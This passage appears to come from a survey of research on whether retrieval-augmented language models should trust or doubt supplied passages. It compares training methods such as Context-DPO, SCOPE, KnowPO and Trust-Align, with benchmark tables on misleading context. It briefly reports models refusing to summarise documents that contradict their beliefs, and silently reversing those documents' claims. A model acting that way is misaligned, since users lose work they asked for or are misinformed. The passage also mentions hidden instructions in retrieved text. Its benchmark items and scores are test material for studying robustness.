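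Huang and colleagues call the behaviour they want *situated faithfulness*: giving the correct answer whether or not the context is correct. They score it as the average of the accuracies with correct and with false passages. GPT-4o averaged 53.9% over six question sets, compared with 70.8% when it had no passages at all. (Half the passages were false, which is far more than most retrieval systems would supply.)

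The 12.5% on RedditQA partly reflects the prompt, which told the model to use the passage. When the prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and put it after the question, GPT-4o mini rose from 12.5% to 79.0% with false posts and lost only 4.5 points with correct ones. Llama-3-8B improved less, from 9.7% to 47.1%. So at least some models without this preference training can adjust how much they trust a document, depending on whether the task is to follow it or to find the truth. A major worry about preference training is that it may weaken this ability.

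### What the methods' authors concede

Long and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their ethics statement, warning that relying too heavily on copied content may lead a model to reproduce biased or incorrect source material word for word. They recommend human oversight and caution in sensitive applications. Yet their main motivating example is medical advice on rare diseases, where clinicians may lack the background to judge an answer, patients often consult a chatbot alone, and both are among the people least likely to notice that a source is wrong.

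CopyPasteLLM also assumes that the context contains enough information to answer the question, as its paper acknowledges. If a user asks about closing days and a leaflet lists only ticket prices, the right reply is that the leaflet doesn't list them. CopyPasteLLM's training includes no such examples, and its tests don't reward this kind of reply. On ConFiQA, "unknown" was an option but never the correct answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* has a stricter design that pairs a passage with a copy in which only the key information is altered. A model that answers whenever a passage looks relevant will fail on the copy.

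Bi and colleagues say in their limitations section that they have not extensively validated Context-DPO in typical retrieval settings. They looked for a trade-off between faithfulness and factuality, and found that the models' TruthfulQA scores fell by less than a point on average. Based on this result, they "strongly advocate" making such training a standard part of alignment.

The stable TruthfulQA scores are reassuring about the trained models' memory, but the benchmark supplies no passages, so it can't settle whether the models accept false ones. Context-DPO changes the probability of an answer given a question *and a document*, while TruthfulQA measures the probability given the question alone. A model could keep all its prior beliefs and still answer against them whenever a document contradicted them. For example, the museum model might answer "Tuesday" when asked directly and "Thursday"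 when it has the misprinted leaflet.

To test this worry, researchers would instead need to give a trained model a misleading passage, ask what is true, and mark the true answer as correct. No published test of Context-DPO or CopyPasteLLM seems to do this. The closest is FollowRAG, one of the benchmarks that Si and colleagues used, which supplies retrieved passages that may be irrelevant or lack the answer and marks responses against the real answers. The Context-DPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 43.8%, and Si and colleagues' own method, Canoe, scored 51.7%. But nobody wrote those passages to deceive, and comparing two trained models can't show whether either became easier to mislead than the model it started from.

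On FaithEval, where the passage always supports a wrong option and accuracy means choosing that option, CopyPasteLLM's best accuracy was 92.8%. It therefore chose the true option at most 7.2% of the time, compared with at most 32.9% for the same model before training. Long and colleagues interpret this accuracy as the degree to which the model believes its context. If they are right, the trained model believed a false account of elementary science in more than nine cases out of ten. Alternatively, it may have learned only to answer from the passage in this kind of exercise. Testing it with a prompt that asks for the truth would help distinguish these explanations.

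Such a test would be easy to run because suitable data exist. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset called Farm, which takes questions that are easy for GPT-4 and pairs each with up to three paragraphs of misinformation. Some of the questions come from TruthfulQA. Testing a model on the TruthfulQA questions with and without the misinformation, before and after Context-DPO, would answer most of the question.

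### Training has already changed whom models believe

Han and colleagues studied instruction tuning rather than preference pairs for faithfulness. Instruction tuning is the general training that teaches a model that only continues text to follow requests. They placed the same misinformation either in the user's turn of a conversation or in the assistant's own earlier turn, and counted how often a model dropped a correct answer it had given without the misinformation.

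All four base models tested were misled most when the misinformation appeared in the assistant's turn. After instruction tuning, all but Qwen2.5-7B were misled most when it came in a separate user turn. This shows that tuning changed whom those three models believed most, not that it made them more gullible overall. In most models, the extra influence of the user turn also shrank as the misinformation grew from one paragraph to three, so the result may apply less to long documents.

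Putting the false paragraph in its own user turn, rather than in the same message as the question, also made every tuned model easier to mislead. The difference was usually between 5 and 8 points, but it averaged 22 for Mistral-7B. This matters for retrieval systems, whose developers may have chosen the prompt layout without considering misinformation.

A simple warning about misinformation helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it made no significant difference to the four open models. *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding* (2026) reports that models did poorly on questions with false passages, including many they could answer from memory, even when the prompt told them to put the correct answer first and treat the passage with scepticism. Huang and colleagues' large gain with GPT-4o mini is therefore probably not typical, and a developer can't rely on a warning to correct a model's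 excessive trust in context.

### How easily misleading context flips a correct answer

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a benchmark called MIST to measure how models respond to good and bad context on the same questions. It has 1,000 items, of which 800 come from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Annotators with science or engineering degrees wrote the other 200, which are longer scenarios about matters such as workplace policy and personal finance. Each item appears in four versions:

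- with no added context;
- with a signal that points to a plausible wrong answer;
- with a signal in the same style that points to the right answer;
- with related text that doesn't help either way.

The signal might be a forum reply, a line from an answer key, a teaching assistant's comment or a sentence from a retrieved document. The question and its correct answer stay the same, so a change in accuracy must come from the added text or from chance. The main metric counts only the questions that a model gets right by itself:

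$$\text{SC2W}=\frac{\text{number right without context and wrong with the misleading signal}}{\text{number right without context}}$$

GPT-5.5 answered 960 of the 1,000 questions correctly without context. Its SC2W was 10.5%, so the misleading signal led it to answer about 100 of those 960 questions incorrectly. The table gives accuracy in percent for five models with no special training against misleading context.

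| Model | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 61.5 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 26.6 |

Irrelevant text hardly affects the strongest models, so their flips are not just the result of a longer prompt. A weak model's SC2W rate is harder to interpret because the metric doesn't subtract ordinary inconsistency, and a model that guesses will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one whatever the added text contains. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are almost equally accurate without context, but 4.7 flips about twice as often, so susceptibility can change a lot with little change in ability.

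The gains and losses in the table also show how often a source must be correct for trusting it to help on average. GPT-5.5 gained 2.5 points from correct signals and lost 9.9 from misleading ones, so at least 80% of the signals would have to be correct. The threshold is 90% for Qwen3-4B and 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, which gains more from correct signals. These thresholds apply to questions that the models can mostly answer without help. On facts that no model could know, such as this month's museum hours, almost any document written in good faith would help.

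Sun and colleagues caution that their rates measure susceptibility, not how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the top two models, but there is little reason to assume that progress alone will remove the problem. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested a different kind of misleading context, using worked examples in the prompt that taught a false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol answered in line with reality in 55.1% of cases, and every other model tested did so in fewer than half, with Gemini 3.5 Flash lowest at 13.6%. Larger Qwen3 base models were better at learning from examples in general but worse at resisting misleading examples.

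### True passages can mislead too

An accurate passage can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the retriever finds a sentence giving the wage on 1 January 2016. The sentence is accurate but answers a different question. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared passages like this with false ones that gave the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both kinds support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure.

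Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 959 multiple-choice questions, with no instruction about how to use the passages. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model chose the lure even though its prior belief was correct.

| What the model sees | False passage | True passage about another case |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading passage alone | 75.4 | 29.3 |
| A correct passage, then the misleading one | 3.9 | 0.5 |
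| The misleading passage, then a correct one | 38.1 | 1.4 |

OLMo-2-13B raises the average for true passages from 20.6% to 29.3%. Order has a large effect for false passages, which is a problem for systems that rank passages by apparent relevance. Both passages came after the question, so the advantage may come from being closest to the question rather than from being first. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested a similar mixture in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 and found that one wrong passage in three was enough to make both models abandon more of the answers they knew. It also found that misleading passages could make wrong answers look more credible.

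Models often fail to notice that a true passage does not apply to the question. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether such a passage applied, the models rejected it 62.4% of the time, although every passage explicitly stated its date, place or subject. When a model had rejected the passage in this separate check, it still chose the lure in 20.3% of cases.

This is a weakness of quotation in particular. An entailment scorer compares an answer with the context, not with the question, so it would pass a word-for-word quotation of the 2016 wage. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) similarly reports that existing methods for raising faithfulness also raise the risk of misinterpreting the context.

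Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the models to answer only from passages that apply to the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the passages were missing or in conflict. With a true passage about another case, the models chose the lure about half as often, at 15.1%, but abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9% and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. With a false passage alone, the lure rate fell only from 75.4% to 69.4%, although the instruction, taken literally, required the models to choose the lure there. With only a correct passage, accuracy dropped from 98.7% to 91.3%. A strict rule of faithfulness can therefore reduce correct answers without offering much protection from false documents.

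### Reporting a claim and asserting it

Trusting the context too little also does harm. Zahraei and colleagues measured this and found gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 points between documents that agree with a model's prior beliefs and documents that contradict them. In one of their examples, a model that extracts information from clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge.

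Those gaps combine several kinds of failure. On safety-related documents that contradicted its beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. For Tulu 3 after preference training, silent reversal was the main failure. Unlike a refusal, a reversed summary gives readers no sign that anything is missing, so they come away believing the opposite of what the document claims. Asking a model to reason first didn't reliably help. It widened the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points and often led Claude to treat a document as parody or a thought experiment.

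Whether a model should defer to a document depends partly on what the user wants from it. Suppose a patient's note records that she takes 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual adult maximum. If her doctor asks for a summary, the model is *reporting* what the note says and must write 8 grams. "Correcting" the figure to 4 would hide an overdose. But if a patient asks how much paracetamol is safe, and the retriever finds a forum post recommending 8 grams a day, a model that repeats the figure as advice is *asserting* the claim itself and could seriously injure someone.

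Some documents also determine the facts they describe. If a company's handbook gives employees ten days to submit their expenses, the deadline is ten days, even if many other companies allow thirty. So it is right to train a model to trust the handbook over its general knowledge of expense policies. But a handbook may be out of date, and it can't determine whether two cleaning chemicals are safe to mix. Retrieved text may also contain hidden instructions to the model, which it should treat as part of the document and not as orders from its user.

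A good answer can often report the source accurately and also warn the doctor, as in "The note records 8 grams a day, which is above the usual maximum." In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3-27B often wrote summaries of this kind, and they counted as faithful. But Context-DPO's main score gives an accurate report with a correction the same mark as an answer that ignores the source.

CopyPasteLLM's pairs may make it even harder to tell a source's claims from the model's own. A sentence copied into an answer without quotation marks or a source reads as the model's own assertion, and in most of the training data an explicit final answer follows it. The candidates with numbered citations, which show the reader where each claim comes from, are rejected. Long and colleagues argue that copied text needs no citation because the copying itself is evidence of where it came from. That works for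 a reader who can search the source for the sentence, but a patient who sees only the chatbot's reply can't tell whether "8 grams a day" is a doctor's recommendation, a stranger's post or the model's own opinion.

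## Can preference pairs teach a model when to trust its context?

If the chosen answer agrees with the passage in every training pair, the training never rewards a model for disregarding a passage. *Selective trust* means following context except when it is misleading or irrelevant, so the training data must include both context to follow and context to disregard. Several teams have built such datasets since 2024, but the datasets cover different cases and, in some of them, reward opposite answers.

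### One pair of answers under four prompts

In August 2026 Sun and colleagues published the MIST benchmark and a training method called Selective Context Preference Optimization (SCOPE). This method is unrelated to the SCOPE described earlier, which uses noise-mixed negatives. It selects questions that a model can answer correctly on its own but gets wrong after reading a misleading signal.

One MIST question asks for the fuel cost of a return trip to a town 200 km away, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, at $2 a litre. Qwen3-4B correctly answers $48. When the prompt adds that the official key gives 24, the model answers $24, which is the one-way cost. Sun and colleagues turn failures like this into training data as follows:

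1. Put 5,000 questions, none of them from MIST, into MIST's four versions: no context, misleading, correct and irrelevant.
2. Run the model on the misleading version. If it answers wrongly, keep its whole response, including the reasoning, as the rejected answer.
3. Take the model's correct response to the version without context as the chosen answer.
4. Put the same two answers under all four prompts, which gives four preference pairs.
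5. Train with the standard loss, drawing a quarter of the pairs from each kind of prompt.

The full loss is therefore a plain average of four ordinary preference losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCOPE}}=\tfrac14\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{misleading}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{irrelevant}}\big)$$

This produced 5,572 pairs from 1,393 questions for Qwen3-4B, and 9,440 pairs from 2,360 questions for Llama-3.2-3B. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so general style reveals little about which one was rejected. But the model wrote the rejected answer after reading the misleading signal, and may mention that signal in the answer. For example, one of Qwen's wrong responses includes the phrase "This aligns with the reference answer". Under a prompt with no reference answer, that phrase alone identifies the rejected response.

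The table gives accuracy on MIST in percent. "Flips" is the SC2W rate, the share of a model's correct answers that the misleading signal overturns. The supervised version trains on SCOPE's chosen answers under the same four prompts, and the misleading-only version trains only on preference pairs from the misleading prompts.

| Model and method | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flips |
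|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| Supervised | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| Misleading-only pairs | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
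| Supervised | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| Misleading-only pairs | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

SCOPE cut flips by about half on Qwen and a third on Llama, without lowering accuracy under any of the other prompts. On Qwen, it repaired 188 of the 331 flips.

After training on misleading cases alone, Llama's accuracy with a *correct* signal fell by 22 points to 56.4%. A model that ignored every signal should score about 70.9%, its accuracy with no signal. Llama scored 14 points below that, so it seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggested, which goes further than the broad distrust of context that Sun and colleagues describe. SCOPE's correct-context pairs discourage this, because their chosen answer is the one the signal supports.

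Those pairs do much less to discourage a model from ignoring the context. The chosen answer is the same under all four prompts, and the model could usually produce it unaided, so it could do well in training without using the signal at all. Neither model seems to have stopped using the signal entirely, but neither learned to benefit more from a correct one. A correct signal raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 after, and Qwen's by 3.6 before and 3.1 after.

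Simpler alternatives also did well. A warning in the prompt brought the flip rate to within two points of SCOPE's on both models, and supervised training did slightly better than SCOPE on Llama. These gaps are about as large as the uncertainty in the figures, and each training run used a single random seed. SCOPE has a clearer advantage in preserving performance when the context is correct, where its Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the supervised one.

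Sun and colleagues tested the construction only on Qwen, by removing or replacing parts of it. Replacing the matched pairs with unmatched or random ones raised flips from 16.3% to 23.6%. Removing the pairs without context, with correct context or with irrelevant context left flips between 15.7% and 17.0% and lowered accuracy under the non-misleading prompts by one or two points. Matching therefore matters more on Qwen than any single control. They did not run this test on Llama, where misleading-only training did the most damage, so it is unclear which of the controls prevented that damage.

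### Does the resistance carry over?

Sun and colleagues also tested the trained models on 300 questions from each of three other datasets. GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, and GSM-Plus changes the wording or numbers in them. The third dataset tests whether a model repeats a user's mistaken belief.

| Test | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, SCOPE | Llama, untrained | Llama, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
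| GSM-IC, accuracy | 98.3 | 99.7 | 80.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM-Plus, accuracy | 84.0 | 87.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| User beliefs, accuracy | 57.0 | 60.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| User beliefs, followed the user's bias | 18.0 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

With 300 questions, a three-point gain is about ten more correct answers. Only Llama's ten-point gain on GSM-IC is clearly large, and misleading-only training scored nearly the same there (90.0%). Neither model became noticeably less likely to go along with the user. Sun and colleagues interpret the results as selective trust that transfers to new tasks. A more cautious interpretation is that SCOPE helped one model ignore distractions and did no harm elsewhere.

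The MIST items most relevant to retrieval systems are those whose misleading signal looks like a retrieved document. On these items, SCOPE reduced but did not eliminate flips, in which the false document overturns a correct answer. The flip rate fell from 52.0% to 24.7% for Qwen and from 45.1% to 29.9% for Llama.

SCOPE's main limit is that it finds its pairs by looking for questions the model already answers correctly without context, so the context has nothing to correct. Such pairs can't teach the museum model to answer "Tuesday" instead of "Monday" when an accurate leaflet gives Tuesday.

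The method's short description leaves out an exception. When the model had no usable correct response of its own, Sun and colleagues used a private note to get one from the same model, then left the note out of the training prompt. They did this for 887 of Llama's 2,360 questions and 82 of Qwen's 1,393. If the model answered wrongly without context, the versions of these pairs with correct context may teach it to accept help. Sun and colleagues don't report results for these questions separately, so their results don't show whether this happens.

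### Pairs for cases where the model is wrong

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's own answer, right or wrong, and builds four-document contexts around it. In the conflicting version, one document supports a different answer and the other three don't answer the question. In the irrelevant version, none of the four answers the question.

Their example asks who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election. The model remembers Joe Biden.

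| Context | Chosen | Rejected | Error in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden has withdrawn, Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee and Mark Kelly may be her running mate | Harris | Biden | Ignoring relevant context |
| The same | Harris | Kelly | Taking the wrong detail from it |
| Lyndon Johnson withdrew in 1968 and Hubert Humphrey replaced him | Biden | Humphrey | Absorbing irrelevant context |

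The chosen answer in the last row is out of date because KnowPO rewards the model's own answer whenever the documents don't help, even if that answer is wrong. In the conflicting version, KnowPO rewards following the document's answer, whether it is true or GPT-4 invented it and a program inserted it. The pairs therefore teach a model to recognise whether a document is relevant, but not whether a relevant document is false.

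The model's own answers tended to be longer than the documents' answers, so the model could learn to tell them apart by length. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by giving all answers a standard format and similar lengths. With this step, Baichuan2-7B followed the conflicting document in 80.6% of cases, compared with 54.5% without it. The researchers also used about equal numbers of pairs that discourage ignoring context and pairs that discourage absorbing it, because a surplus of either type improved one behaviour at the expense of the other.

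After training, Baichuan2-7B followed the conflicting document in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.5%. Given irrelevant documents, it kept its own answer in 38.8% of cases, up from 9.8%. For Llama-2-13B, the two figures rose from 52.7% to 76.1% and from 12.0% to 44.6%. Most of these gains came from an earlier stage, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same kinds of contexts. That stage alone took Llama-2-13B to 76.0% and 42.9%. The preference stage helped Baichuan2-7B more, adding 9.6 and 2.3 points.

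Zhang and colleagues also asked the trained models the training questions without any documents. The models gave the conflicting answers less than 5% of the time, so they had not simply memorised those answers. Bi and colleagues did not report this check for Context-DPO.

### Selecting pairs by whether retrieval helped

In *RPO*, Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) choose their pairs by accuracy. They ask a model each question with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages, keep only the questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct, and use the correct answer as the chosen one. In the museum example, the pair would favour the leaflet's answer if an accurate leaflet corrected the model's "Monday", but would favour the model's answer from memory if that was correct and a misprinted leaflet led it to a wrong one. RPO thus trains the model both to follow context and to trust its memory over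 it, using misleading passages that come from real retrieval failures.

RPO also adds a term to the loss. In the notation used earlier, the scaled margin becomes

$$\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\;\pm\;\frac{\beta}{|D|}\,\Delta(D)$$

$\Delta(D)$ is the change in the log-probability of the retrieved text, given the question, and $|D|$ is the length of that text. The sign is positive if the passages helped and negative if they did harm. Training therefore makes helpful passages more probable and harmful ones less probable, which Yan and colleagues regard as an implicit judgement of relevance. The model doesn't compute this term when it answers a question, so any benefit has to come indirectly, through parameters it uses both to predict the retrieved text and to answer.

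The mathematical case for RPO's extra term is weaker than the paper suggests. The RPO paper argues that the constant $Z(x)$ no longer cancels because the two answers come from different prompts. That would be true if training scored each answer under its own prompt, but RPO's final loss scores both with the passage included, as SSFO does.

The term seems to help in practice. On Llama-2-7B, RPO beat ordinary preference training by 1.0 to 5.9 points on four question sets. With Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy over plain retrieval from 59.0% to 65.4% on PopQA, from 41.3% to 51.9% on Natural Questions and from 65.8% to 74.4% on TriviaQA. But resistance to bad retrieval remained weak. When every passage for PopQA was wrong, RPO raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy only from 18.6% to 23.5%, compared with 19.3% for ordinary preference training.

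A likely reason is that a model often can't tell the two kinds of conflict apart. RPO's labels come from an answer key, which isn't available when somebody asks a new question. When a passage contradicts what the model remembers, the model has only indirect cues, such as its own confidence and the passage's plausibility. It can redo the calculation on MIST's arithmetic questions, but it can't work out a fact such as a museum's closing day by reasoning.

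### Adding "I don't know"

Sometimes neither the model nor its context has the answer. To include this case, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sort questions into four quadrants by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. They sample several answers from the model without passages and count the question as known if enough are correct. They then use GPT-4o to check whether the passages contain the answer.

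| Does the model know? | Is the answer in the passages? | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | A wrong answer influenced by the passages, or "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | A wrong answer with or without the passages, or "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | A wrong answer with or without the passages, or the correct answer |

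The correct answer is rejected in the last row because neither source supports it, so it would be a guess, and rewarding it would encourage more guessing. The dataset has 10,000 pairs. Training combines the preference loss with a supervised loss on the chosen answers and a small loss for predicting the quadrant.

The method starts from models that earlier teams fine-tuned to cope with poor retrieval. One of these, based on Llama-2-7B, never abstained. After the new training, it abstained on 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer. Its overall accuracy, which counts these abstentions as correct, rose from 46.2% to 64.1%.

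All of that gain came from abstaining. On questions that at least one source could answer, the share of correct answers fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. Where only the passages had the answer, it fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. Of the model's "I don't know" replies, 38% were to questions that a source could have answered. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

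Without the supervised loss, the model abstained on only 3.5% of the questions that neither source could answer. Without the preference loss, it abstained on 78.6% of them but correctly answered only 38.8% of the others. At least in this case, preference pairs kept the model from abstaining too readily, which imitation alone did not.

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) apply a stricter rule. The model should answer only from the documents and refuse if they don't support an answer, even if it could answer from its training. Their dataset, Trust-Align, starts from about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. GPT-4 writes each chosen answer by joining the correct claims that the documents support and citing a source for each. If the documents support none of the correct claims, the chosen response is a refusal.

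They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and collected about 41,000 of its faulty responses to use as the rejected answers. The faults were inaccurate answers, unwarranted answers, unwarranted refusals, redundant citations and citations that didn't support the claim. They kept the more severe half, which left about 19,000 pairs.

The Trust-Align paper scores models on refusing the right questions, making the claims the documents support, and citing those documents properly, then averages the three scores. Llama-3 models trained with Trust-Align beat competing methods by 13.4 points on ASQA, 28.9 on QAMPARI and 13.7 on ELI5, three question sets that need long or multi-part answers. Citation quality improved most, by 27 to 32 points. Trust-Align thus rewards the kind of cited answer that CopyPasteLLM's pairs reject.

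### Why the two contexts should share a question

*Divide-Then-Align* puts different questions in different quadrants, which could give a model a shortcut. Questions that neither source can answer are probably more obscure, so the model could learn to abstain when a question looks obscure, without checking the passages.

An October 2026 study, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, shows that this kind of shortcut can badly distort training. On PFaithBench, its benchmark of paired contexts, 35 of 39 existing models answered without evidence more often than they abstained when they had it.

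The study then trained models by reinforcement learning. When the context was insufficient, "I don't know" scored 1 and any answer scored −1. When the context was sufficient, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0 and "I don't know" scored −1. The questions came from two sources, one multi-hop and one single-hop. Three versions of the training data differed only in how they combined these sources with the two kinds of context. The table gives error rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

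| Training data | Multi-hop: answers without evidence | Multi-hop: abstains despite evidence | Single-hop: answers without evidence | Single-hop: abstains despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both contexts for every question (PairContext) | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

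In the two mismatched versions, the model largely learned to answer one type of question and abstain on the other. PairContext removes question type as a cue, because the two versions of a question differ only in their context. SCOPE's ablation supports the same conclusion with a different training algorithm.

The ratio of sufficient to insufficient contexts in the training data also matters. After training only on sufficient contexts, both Llama models in the test answered every question that lacked evidence. No model reliably switched between answering and abstaining when trained only on insufficient contexts. An even mix worked best, as it had for KnowPO.

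PairContext does not teach a model to doubt false passages. On ConFiQA's altered passages, which were not in the training data, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 47.0% of the time after training, up from 29.6%. When the context is insufficient but the model can answer correctly from memory, KnowPO and *Divide-Then-Align* reward that answer, while PairContext and Trust-Align penalise it. Which rule is better depends on the use. A tool that reports what a patient's file contains shouldn't fill gaps from memory, but a general assistant often should.

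### Choosing between two finished answers

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a system that keeps the language model frozen. The model answers each question from memory and again from the passage, reasoning three times for each. It then evaluates its own reasoning, and two small predictors use its hidden states to estimate the chance that each answer is correct. SABER returns the more promising answer, or abstains if both estimates are below a threshold.

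The most relevant comparison is with CR-DPO, a method from *To Trust or Not to Trust?* that uses preference pairs to teach the model to judge which source to rely on. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right.

| Question set | Only the passage answer is right: CR-DPO | SABER | Only the memory answer is right: CR-DPO | SABER |
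|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 60.1 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 72.2 |
| ConflictQA | 94.9 | 97.0 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| ConflictBank | 50.3 | 97.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| TriviaQA | 95.8 | 66.7 | 88.7 | 98.6 |
| Natural Questions | 79.4 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 65.3 |

SABER's largest leads are on ConFiQA and ConflictBank. CR-DPO's lead on TriviaQA appears to be based on 24 questions, judging from the percentages. On both three-billion-parameter models tested, SABER had higher overall accuracy on all five sets. When allowed to abstain, the Llama-3.1-8B version of SABER answered 65.0% of questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best prompted method answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong.

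These results suggest that a model's internal state contains usable information about which answer to trust, and preference training might teach the model to act on it. But the predictors learned from the same five datasets that the test questions came from, so they may partly recognise the look of each dataset's false passages. SABER also needs six rounds of reasoning for every question.

The table below shows what each training method rewards, depending on whether the model answers correctly without the context and on what the context contains. *Divide-Then-Align* doesn't separate wrong context from insufficient context, and Trust-Align and PairContext don't account for whether the model is right without the context. "SCOPE (part)" refers to the questions for which the model needed a private note.

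| Model alone | Context | Rewards the correct answer | Rewards a wrong answer | Rewards "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | SCOPE, Divide-Then-Align, Trust-Align, PairContext | | |
| Right | Wrong | SCOPE, RPO, Divide-Then-Align | Context-DPO, KnowPO | |
| Right | Insufficient | SCOPE, KnowPO, RPO, Divide-Then-Align | | Trust-Align, PairContext |
| Wrong | Right | KnowPO, RPO, Divide-Then-Align, Trust-Align, PairContext, SCOPE (part) | | |
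| Wrong | Wrong | SCOPE (part) | KnowPO | Divide-Then-Align |
| Wrong | Insufficient | SCOPE (part) | KnowPO | Divide-Then-Align, Trust-Align, PairContext |
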